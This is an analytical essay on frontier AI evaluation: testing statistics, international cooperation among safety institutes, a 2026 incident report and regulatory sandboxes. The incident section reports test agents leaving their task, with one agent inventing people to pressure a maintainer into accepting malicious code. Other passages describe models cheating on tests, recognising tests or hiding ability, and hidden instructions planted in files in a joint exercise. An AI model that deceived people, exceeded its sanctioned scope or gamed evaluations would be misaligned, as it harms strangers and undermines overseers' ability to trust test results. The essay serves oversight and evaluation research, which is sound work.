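Small samples are less of a problem when the result is extreme. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model solved a cyber range called Zero Energy in all 12 runs. The confidence interval for 12 out of 12 is about 76% to 100%, so the model can clearly solve the range most of the time. But a model that failed all 12 runs could still have a true success rate of up to 24%, enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

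These intervals cover only chance variation on a single task. The choice of tasks is another source of error, which repeating the same tasks does not remove. In its publication AI 800-3, NIST argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model when they analyse results. Doing so makes them state their assumptions about the sources of variation.

Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time on average, and its success rates on different tasks have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks give a standard error of about ten points, while one attempt at each of a hundred tasks, the same total, gives less than five. New tasks therefore add more information about general ability than repeats do, although writing a realistic hacking task takes far more work than rerunning an old one. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues testing where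 uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is good enough.

Uplift studies need even more care, because each extra observation requires another person. If 30 of 100 people succeed with a model and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the 95% interval for the uplift runs from about −2 to 22 percentage points, so the model might have made no difference. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 4 to 16 points. NIST published its draft guidance on such studies, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026.

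### Ability that testers fail to draw out

Success on a test normally proves that a model can do the task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore describes test results as a lower bound on ability.

Testers can underestimate a model by giving it too small a computing budget. In mid-2026 AISI showed that raising the usual limits on how much computing an agent may use changed its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve, and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. Earlier work with Irregular, a private company that tests models, had shown that recent models need large budgets to display their full hacking ability.

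Changes in testing budgets make comparisons over time harder to interpret. If testers double their budget between two models, part of the apparent progress comes from the larger budget. Publishing each model's results at several budgets would help. If the success rate is still climbing at the largest budget, an attacker with a larger one could probably succeed more often.

### Models that cheat or recognise a test

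A success doesn't prove ability if the model cheated. It may have found a published solution on the internet or exploited a fault in the program that marks its work. Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts, but copied the answer in 12 of those 40. Counting the 12 as failures gives a success rate of 28%, while leaving them out gives 28 of 88, or 32%. Neither figure is obviously right, because the model might have solved some of the 12 without copying, so testers need to say which method they used.

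The American center has also studied cheating in agent evaluations. To detect it, evaluators have to read the record of what the agent did, which can be very long. AISI's open-source tool Transect helps them follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record. Cutting off internet access removes one way to cheat but makes some cyber tests less realistic.

A model may also work out that it is in a test and behave better than it otherwise would, or hide what it can do. Good behaviour in a test the model can recognise is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated test environment to see how much it could learn. Despite the engineers' initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's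 research.

### Official guidance on testing

Both governments are still drafting guidance on how to do this work well. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, open for comment until 31 March 2026, acknowledged that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". In August NIST published another draft, described in its *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that organisations would follow four stages to build an assessment suited to their own purposes instead of relying on a standard test.

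The British guidance of 12 October deals more with when to test. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that some risks now appear while a model is still in development. An evaluation just before release would come too late for those risks. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the guidance as addressing gaps during both training and evaluation.

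AISI does not want to make its recommendations compulsory. It hopes to develop them with companies, and they may later inform formal technical standards.

### Agents that acted against real people

On 4 August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents it was testing had taken harmful action on the live internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff were comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. They had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents open internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it too. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the 122 runs.

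| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Number of actions | 95% interval for the share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 11% to 35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% to 8% |

The intervals are only a rough guide, because they assume that each run was independent. But one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind.

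In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer, someone who looks after the project's code, to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the cases, but in several of them only an alert person had prevented harm.

The institute's general security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. But the agents had taken their first unsanctioned actions three days earlier, on 25 July. Nobody was using a system built to detect when the agents left their task.

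The agents used internet access that AISI had given them, and nobody had told them to leave real people alone. They had not broken out of their test environment or attacked AISI's own systems. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. This made the tests less safe and the results less reliable, since failing such a task is weak evidence about a model's ability. The faulty instructions do not fully explain what happened, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had all the instructions they needed.

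### Did the model know the people were real?

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

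Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. The July incident supports this recommendation, because a model that wrongly decides its surroundings are simulated can do real damage.

Improved behaviour in tests is just as hard to interpret. Both AISI and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may be better trained, or they may be more aware of being tested. More simulations of the same kind cannot easily separate these explanations, so records of how the models behave in ordinary work would be more informative. Newer models do not always behave better, however. In September AISI found that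 GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

### The pause and the new safeguards

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. Because of the pause, it could not have run its most demanding cyber tests on the models of 22 September even if it had received them in time. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing.

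The institute had promised three changes and reported that it had made them, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre:

- It tightened its controls on internet access. Staff now have to justify giving agents access, which had been normal in cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard there.
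- It introduced monitoring that follows an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- It reviewed how it designs tests. Its engineers are to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and to check that each task has a permitted solution.

AISI does not present the danger as over. It calls these changes a first phase and has resumed most, but not all, of its testing. It had already written in August that "no organisation's defences remain sufficient indefinitely". In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) set the demanding goal that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave.

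Safer tests may also be less accurate. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes most of the problems in the company's own evaluations to controls on internet access, but argues that some access is at times critical for a realistic test. Real attackers use the internet, so a model without it may look less dangerous than it is. Engineers could build an imitation internet, but any flaw in it would give the model another clue that it was being tested.

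Developers may also become more cautious about outside testing. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will review its arrangements with third-party testers, including requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test. One of OpenAI's models was involved in a separate incident at Irregular on 29 July. Such checks are reasonable, but they give a company more influence over how outsiders test its models.

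### American practices for incidents

In October 2026 the American center at NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices cover preparing for an incident, detecting it, responding, recovering and reporting.

The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits. This excludes cases where an agent follows an attacker's hidden instructions. The events at AISI appear to qualify, because limits can be implicit and the institute clearly had not meant its agents to deceive strangers. A "near-miss" is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without causing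 one.

Several of the practices address weaknesses that AISI found in its own set-up. Operators should tell agents exactly what the task covers, restrict them to approved network addresses where possible, and route necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also expect agents to often find and exploit configuration mistakes. AISI did better on the later stages, from shutting down the agents to contacting the people affected.

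The practices ask organisations to notify the government and share information publicly, but no law requires them to. NIST is still developing the wider system. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 participants and lists the work still to do, including updated incident response guidelines and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users.

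### Do such incidents discredit public testing?

*Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some critics thought AISI had made an obvious mistake by giving the agents open internet access, especially after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Others doubted that the agents had gone "rogue", since testers who set a hacking task should expect hacking. The software developer Willison (2026) introduced the news with the words "It happened again". In the critics' view, a government must show that it can contain unfiltered models before it asks developers to remove their filters for its testers.

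Defenders reply that public testers exist to find such behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents in their own tests, so ending public testing would leave this dangerous work to companies with more reason to keep quiet about accidents. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, praised AISI's evaluation. The institute also released some of its prompts, which neither company had done after its own incidents.

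The critics are right about the test set-up, and AISI largely agrees with them. The finding still has some value, because simulations produced the same behaviour, including in models from other developers. The faulty instructions of July therefore cannot fully explain it. But the simulations also show that researchers can study the behaviour without exposing strangers to it, which supports the critics. Defenders can answer that nobody had thought to build such a simulation until the real incident showed what to look for.

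Two reviews would help decide whether AISI should keep running its riskiest tests. AISI is checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour. If it finds many earlier cases that nobody noticed, its claim to strong safety practices will look doubtful. It also said in August that it intended to have METR, an independent evaluation group, review the incident. An outside reviewer is better placed than AISI to judge whether staff ignored warnings.

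The most useful evidence would be the institute's record under its new controls. About 300 consecutive runs without an incident would show with 95% confidence that the incident rate was below 1%, provided the tasks were as hard and the models as capable as those in July. AISI could publish the number of runs, incidents and near-misses each quarter without revealing anything about its test questions. If agents reach real people again despite the new controls, there will be a strong case for limiting AISI's most dangerous tests to closed simulations, even though the results would be less realistic.

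## Should countries test models together or separately?

If ten governments each tested every frontier model alone, all ten would have to solve the measurement and containment problems that the British institute faced in July 2026, and developers would have to deal with ten sets of testers. Testing together would avoid much of this duplication. But a government that shares its tests may also reveal secrets about weapons, hacking and its own companies' products. Most governments therefore share some kinds of work and do others alone.

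### Reasons to test together and reasons to test alone

Shared testing lets institutes combine skills that none of them has alone. The British institute can build a cyber range, but it would struggle to find staff who can judge an AI agent's behaviour in both Telugu and Kiswahili. Using the same methods, including equal computing budgets, also makes the institutes' results comparable.

Joint testing would save developers time. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announces new agreements with both the American center and the British institute, and a company that dealt with ten institutes separately would need ten agreements. If each institute wanted a new model for two weeks and the company could support two institutes at a time, testing would take ten weeks. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, adds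 that common standards make developers less tempted to move to the country with the weakest standards.

One argument for testing models at home first is that it helps protect secrets. If ten institutes each had an independent 2% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. A leak could show attackers how to draw dangerous abilities out of a model, or give competitors the test results of an unreleased product. Governments with frontier developers on their territory have more to lose from such leaks.

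Governments also want to make their own decisions about AI. In *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), G20 ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while leaving room for international discussions. A government that takes this view may consider a foreign institute's findings but will decide for itself which models its citizens can use.

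Separate testing has a scientific advantage too. If two institutes each miss a dangerous ability 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if they run the same faulty test, they will usually make the same mistake, and the second test adds little. Thurnherr calls this risk a research "monoculture". Institutes can reduce it by agreeing on how to report results while each keeps some test tasks of its own.

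### The Network

The main forum for joint work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the Centre for Future Generations, ten countries and the EU agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to create it. The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting in San Francisco that November. Germany and Italy joined the Seoul agreement but are not members themselves, although the EU is.

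Members met in Vancouver in July 2025 and in San Diego that December, when they dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. That focus probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the Network, since it had removed "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier.

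The Network planned to meet again at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and it met in Seoul in July alongside a machine-learning conference. The UK AI Security Institute's account of the Seoul meeting, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), lists the same ten members as before: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

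### What the joint exercises found

The Network held its first two joint testing exercises in November 2024 and February 2025. Members learned from them that small changes in method can greatly alter a result. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Models answered questions in conversation and behaved safely about 99% of the time in the best combinations of model and risk.

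The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents and was the largest up to then. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led a part on hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both in detail.

In Singapore's part, two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send away private data or money. In a third kind, the request was innocent but easy to handle badly, such as posting tweets from a file when one of them contained a password. The tools were simulated, so the agents could do no real damage.

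Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and people who spoke the languages then judged it too. The institutes did not name any of the models.

| Model | Role | Average across languages | Range across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed) | Agent | Passed about 46% of tasks | 33% to 57% |
| B (smaller, open-weight) | Agent | Passed about 23% | 14% to 35% |
| C (large, closed) | Judge | Disagreed with people on about 23% | 15% to 36% |
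| D (smaller, open-weight) | Judge | Disagreed with people on about 28% | 23% to 41% |

Model A failed 54% of tasks, but not necessarily by doing harm. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The agents' scores were much lower than the 99% in the earlier exercise, but the two exercises used different models and questions, so only the direction of the difference deserves much weight.

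The evidence on languages is weaker still. Safeguards worked slightly better in English overall, but only for Model A. Each agent attempted each task once. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 46%, the standard error is about four percentage points, so a gap of up to about 11 points between two languages could be chance. Translation mistakes added to the uncertainty, because a tool could stop working when translators changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool.

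The findings about the judge models are more useful, because many institutes use models to grade test results. In one task, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judge models classed the request as harmless. They were usually more lenient than human judges, except in Mandarin Chinese, and were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that relied on them would therefore tend to overestimate safety, especially in the languages that developers test least.

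In the hacking part of the joint exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on two public sets of hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each task, and then varied the settings. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. The institute warned that stronger models might behave differently, and its own tests in 2026 showed that they do. In the joint exercise, the models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

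The exercise shows that pooling skills works. Kenya, which has no institute, wrote ten fraud tasks and analysed records of the hacking tests. South Korea checked whether the randomness setting affected the agents' safety and found no significant difference. The exercise is weaker evidence on whether separate laboratories would reach the same result, because Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests itself and sent the records to the other institutes for marking. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a smaller test in more realistic settings, in which Singapore and South Korea checked whether agents could do customer service and office work without leaking data.

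### Points of agreement and open questions

In February 2026 the Network published eight points on which its members agree, listed in UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

1. Testers should decide what an evaluation is for before they design it.
2. They should explain their methods so that, in principle, others can repeat the work.
3. They should fit the test to its purpose, for example by measuring either the best a model can do or how it performs in ordinary use.
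4. They should check the quality of both the design and the results, for instance by reading records of what the model did.
5. They should report each evaluation separately.
6. They should make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
7. They should state the uncertainty and make the test realistic enough for its results to apply elsewhere.
8. They should consider different languages and cultures.

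Few scientists would object to any of these eight points, but none sets a threshold for severe risk. At the 2024 Seoul summit, governments and companies had promised to develop shared thresholds. Two institutes could therefore follow all eight points, get the same score for a model and still disagree about whether it is too dangerous to release.

The Network also left five questions open. Members did not agree on whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, or on how flexible a standard report should be. The other three were what to test first, what to publish, and how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it.

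Members had addressed those last three in their own papers by July. France's institute recommends asking which decision a test will inform and starting with a cheap version. Singapore's institute suggests building realistic test environments and judging both the result and how the system reaches it. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except about dangerous test questions and ways around safeguards.

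The Network also completed its first best-practice guide, mainly for independent testers. It covers choosing a benchmark, keeping conditions comparable, drawing out a model's ability, and recording what happened. The Network plans to cover agents next.

### Has America left joint testing?

Rost argued in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) that the Network had weakened because the United States had withdrawn from joint testing commitments. The participant lists for the second and third joint testing exercises partly support this. Both list the same nine members, and the United States is not among them. Japan AISI's notice about the two exercises, *共同テスト演習の評価レポートが公表されました*, mentions ten participating countries, but the published reports do not name a tenth.

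The United States stayed active in the Network's other work. The American center hosted the San Diego meeting, and the Network's guide builds on NIST's draft advice about benchmarks. In February 2026 CAISI said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. By helping write the methods, the US government can influence how other countries test American products, even if it takes no part in the exercises.

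In late 2024 the British and American institutes also jointly tested two American models, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before their release. The AI Security Institute published the o1 evaluation on 18 December 2024, a month before Donald Trump returned to office.

The two institutes tested together again in July 2026, three months after Rost's paper. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. They published their findings a week later, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, so defenders learned roughly what the model could do before anyone could download it.

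Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step simulated attack that the British institute also uses in its own comparisons. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 averaged 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 40%. On 41 tasks that involved attacking browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the simulated attack or the browser tasks.

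America has therefore not abandoned joint testing, but Rost was right that it had pulled back from the Network's shared exercises. The 2026 test also required less of the two governments than the 2024 tests did, because it used a Chinese model. Both governments want to know what such a model can do, and neither has to protect its developer. A joint test of an unreleased American model would be better evidence that the old cooperation has returned.

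### Who tests first

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before the British institute did. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official's first reason as "Because they're American companies". Earlier that year, according to Bloomberg, the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

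The security argument has some force, because a model that finds software flaws endangers anyone who has not yet fixed them, and every additional laboratory could leak it. But it justifies delaying access for foreign customers more than for foreign testers. The British institute tells developers about the weaknesses it finds, which protects Americans too, and both governments could test a model at the same time. The argument also no longer applies once a company puts the model on general sale.

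The administration reversed its request after 17 days. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October, and the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carries a Reuters account of it. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents, and Reuters saw signs of a softer position on safety overall.

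The reversal restored permission to share models but gave Britain no right to them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute make more use of Britain's position outside the two AI superpowers and act as an honest broker on technical questions. A written agreement would help more directly. It could give Washington a fixed head start of, say, ten days, after which developers could share the model with British testers without further permission. That would meet the American concern and still leave time for tests before release.

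Britain has meanwhile looked for other partners. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). These countries can share methods and staff with Britain, but working with them cannot replace access to American models.

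### What institutes should share

Thurnherr proposes a way to decide what the British and American institutes should tell the rest of the Network. For any information that would be useful to others, an official asks whether it could contain a company's secrets or other sensitive material, and whether a leak could help someone build a more capable model or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the institute shares the information by default. If an answer is unclear, officials weigh the case against national priorities. If an answer is clearly yes, they keep the information from the Network but may still give it to a trusted ally.

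| Share by default | Decide case by case | Keep from the Network |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for evaluation and risk management | Early research findings | Test results before a model's release |
| Testing software such as Inspect | Test results after release | Access to unreleased models |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Detailed test methods | Model weights and other trade secrets |
| Lessons about running an institute | Forecasts of abilities and risks | Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

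The proposal fits a voluntary system well. If the British institute passed a developer's unreleased results to nine other governments, the developer might stop cooperating, and the whole Network would learn less. Thurnherr expects the balance to change if institutes gain legal powers to demand information, because they would depend less on the companies' trust. The European AI Office already has such powers, but it would still have to protect trade secrets.

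The last entry in the table looks too cautious after the events of 2026. A detailed report of a break-in could show thieves how to steal a model, as Thurnherr fears. But OpenAI's slow warning to Australia about the agent in one of the country's government services shows that saying nothing is risky too. Thurnherr allows for less detailed reports, which should probably be shared by default. A notice that named the model, the date and the kind of system affected would let other governments check their own networks without revealing how the attack worked.

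Holding back results until release is easier to justify, but it means that a country that imports its models is warned only when its citizens can already use them. An institute could shorten the delay by giving partners a brief verdict a few days before release, if the developer agrees, and the details afterwards.

### The Manchester Compact and China

Britain wants governments to go beyond shared methods and agree on principles. Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to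 trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham has promised that the British institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and has offered its expertise to other countries. Helping them will compete with model testing for staff time. The latest Budget added £500 million for a package that includes frontier testing but also cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

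The third aim matters most for joint testing, because it raises the question of who the independent experts would be. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) imagined the Network growing into an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries would first run evaluations together, then agree on safeguards, and eventually allow inspections of data centres. Access to advanced chips would give them a reason to join. Rost doubts that the nuclear model transfers. Inspectors can count centrifuges, but while a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, it can't prove that a model lacks one. An AI agency could therefore check more reliably whether a developer had followed agreed procedures than whether its model was safe.

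The negotiations will be difficult. As recently as September, G20 ministers committed to national sovereignty in the Carolina Principles. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which relays a Politico report, says the plan must reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies on a tight timetable. Britain is putting the agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so slow negotiations could also delay the statutory access to models that a parliamentary committee has called for.

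One advantage of the G20 is that it includes China. The Network leaves China out, although Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. There are good reasons not to give a rival state detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities, but testing can suffer without any contact. In the Kimi K3 test, the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the British and American institutes to a few tests, and they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark. Even a basic arrangement with Chinese testers could have provided a more suitable copy of the model for a few days.

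Much of the information Thurnherr proposes sharing by default, such as definitions of an incident and standards for reporting a test, would give China little military or commercial benefit. Western and Chinese institutes could start by sharing that information. They could then each test the same open-weight model for well-known weaknesses and exchange results, without anyone having to hand over secret test questions or an unreleased product.

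The Network could try something similar among its own members. Several institutes would test the same model separately, seal their results and then compare them. If their scores differed by no more than chance would explain, a small country could rely on a partner's test and spend its money on something else. Cooperation will have worked for developers when an institute accepts another's result and cancels its own test, and for governments outside the United States when they receive warnings about an American model before it is released in their countries.

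## Do sandboxes make AI safer or only loosen the rules?

A safety institute that tests a frontier model gives the developer little besides information about the model's weaknesses. A regulatory sandbox also helps a firm reach the market, and people disagree about whether the public benefits as much as the firm.

Supporters expect supervised trials to find faults early and teach regulators how a technology works, which would make products from sandboxes less harmful than similar products from outside. Critics expect a few chosen firms to get lighter treatment and a seal of approval. Some legal scholars call this danger "risk-washing", meaning that a product looks safer than it is because it was in a sandbox. If the critics are right, sandbox firms should attract investors more easily even though their products are no safer than anyone else's.

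### The evidence from British finance

The best evidence comes from the oldest sandbox, the FCA's scheme for British financial firms. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, studied the first five groups of firms, which entered between November 2016 and April 2019. The FCA had accepted 118 of 375 applicants, and 56 of those firms had good enough records for the main analysis. Because the groups entered at different times, the researchers could compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later. In simplified form, their model is:

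log(1 + capital raised)ᵢₜ = β × enteredᵢₜ + firmᵢ + quarterₜ + errorᵢₜ

"Entered" is 0 until firm *i* joins the sandbox and 1 from then on. The firm term controls for whatever stays constant about a firm, such as its industry, and the quarter term controls for booms and slumps that affect every firm. β is the remaining change linked to entry.

The estimate was about 0.15, or 15% more capital, which is roughly $700,000 on a deal of average size. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, from an average of 6.1%. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, so the 15% combines raising money more often with raising larger sums.

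Cornelli and colleagues also matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never entered. By early 2022, 75% of the sandbox firms were still in business, compared with 60% of the others. Because the sample is small, the rough 95% confidence interval for that 15-point gap is wide, from 1 to 29 points.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, examined the same scheme and reached a less favourable result. They paired each sandbox firm with a fast-growing start-up from the same industry and founding year, which gave 46 pairs for company accounts and 38 for fundraising. They then asked separately whether sandbox firms differed from the others and whether sandbox firms improved after entry.

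| Average | Matched firms | Sandbox firms before entry | Sandbox firms after entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 11 | 19 | 25 |
| Share of quarters in which the firm raised capital | 12.8% | 19.6% | 16.2% |

The sandbox firms were already larger and better at raising money before they joined. None of the changes after entry was statistically significant. Hellmann and colleagues concluded that the sandbox mainly selected stronger firms.

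The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hellmann and colleagues estimated the change in fundraising after entry with a 95% interval of about −8 to +6 percentage points, which includes the 3.1-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found. The Hellmann study, the smaller of the two, therefore can't rule out a useful effect.

Admitting stronger firms can easily make a sandbox look effective when it isn't. Suppose strong firms have an 80% chance of surviving and weak firms a 50% chance, whether or not they enter a sandbox. If five-sixths of the admitted firms are strong, but only a third of the comparison firms are, survival will be 75% in the sandbox and 60% outside it. These rates match the British data, even though the sandbox in this example has no effect. Matching firms by age and industry reduces the problem, but researchers cannot match them by the quality of their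 ideas, which is what the FCA looks for. The FCA also keeps its list of rejected applicants private, so outsiders cannot compare narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected firms.

Hellmann and colleagues did find signs of a wider benefit. After a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of them raised money after a year. Newcomers may have learned from the sandbox firms which products the regulator would accept. But the researchers checked each outcome at nine points in time and found a clear link at only a few, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

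The two studies measured business success through capital, survival and staff numbers, but not safety. A firm can do well on all three while selling products that harm its customers. Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to assess the effect on consumers. They found that money came especially from foreign and first-time investors, which fits both sides' predictions. Those investors know least about a firm, so they gain most from real information about it, but they are also most likely to rely on a seal of approval. To tell which happened, researchers would need to count complaints, losses and compensation claims.

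### What sandboxes for AI have measured

AI sandboxes have produced findings about particular products and about testing procedures. The best evidence that trials find faults early comes from Britain's AI Airlock for medical software, where a test in real use showed how often a note-taking tool went beyond its stated purpose. However, the company might have found this on its own, and one product is not enough to show how often trials catch faults that firms would miss. The Airlock's outside evaluation measured participants' satisfaction. Singapore's pilot produced lessons about how to test.

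Spain's pilot, which led to guidelines for other firms, chose its 12 systems from 44 applications. They include tools for rating borrowers, transcribing emergency calls, recognising faces and screening job applicants. Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, reports that innovation or technical complexity counted for 20% of an applicant's score. The 12 were therefore chosen to differ from the other 32, so a simple comparison of the two groups would have the same problem as the British data.

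There is fairly good evidence that sandboxes teach regulators something, because they have produced guidance that other firms can read. Evidence that they reduce harm is still missing, since none of these three schemes has published a comparison with similar firms outside the sandbox or a count of harms after products went on sale.

### Capacity, coordination and attractiveness

Ahern's study of the EU AI Act identifies three problems that could keep the Act's sandboxes from working as intended. One is capacity, because an authority needs staff who can apply expertise in AI, product safety and fundamental rights to a single product. Financial sandboxes have needed a lot of staff time even though their regulators knew the industry well. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, Ahern found in August 2025 that only Spain had a sandbox running and 16 countries had announced no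 plans. An authority short of experts may overlook a fault and then write a favourable report, which would be worse than no report because others would rely on it.

Coordination is difficult within a country and across the EU. Software that screens job applicants may concern the equality body and the data protection authority as well as the office that runs the sandbox. Authorities in two countries may read the same article of the Act differently, or give advice that later conflicts with the official technical standards. The Czech government may avoid conflicts with the standards by having its standards agency set up the sandbox.

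Attracting firms to sandboxes is a problem because firms have other ways to comply. They can follow harmonised standards once these exist, hire lawyers, pay a private company for testing, or ask the AI Office's planned help desk. In a sandbox, a firm must show trade secrets to officials who may also deal with its competitors. If the officials find a serious fault and suspend the trial, the AI Office learns of it too. Ahern reports that some advisers expect well-resourced firms to stay away.

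The 44 applications in Spain suggest demand for sandboxes, at least for a free scheme with few places. But firms that know their product is weak have the most reason to avoid inspection. If they stay out, the products in sandboxes will look safer than average even before officials examine them.

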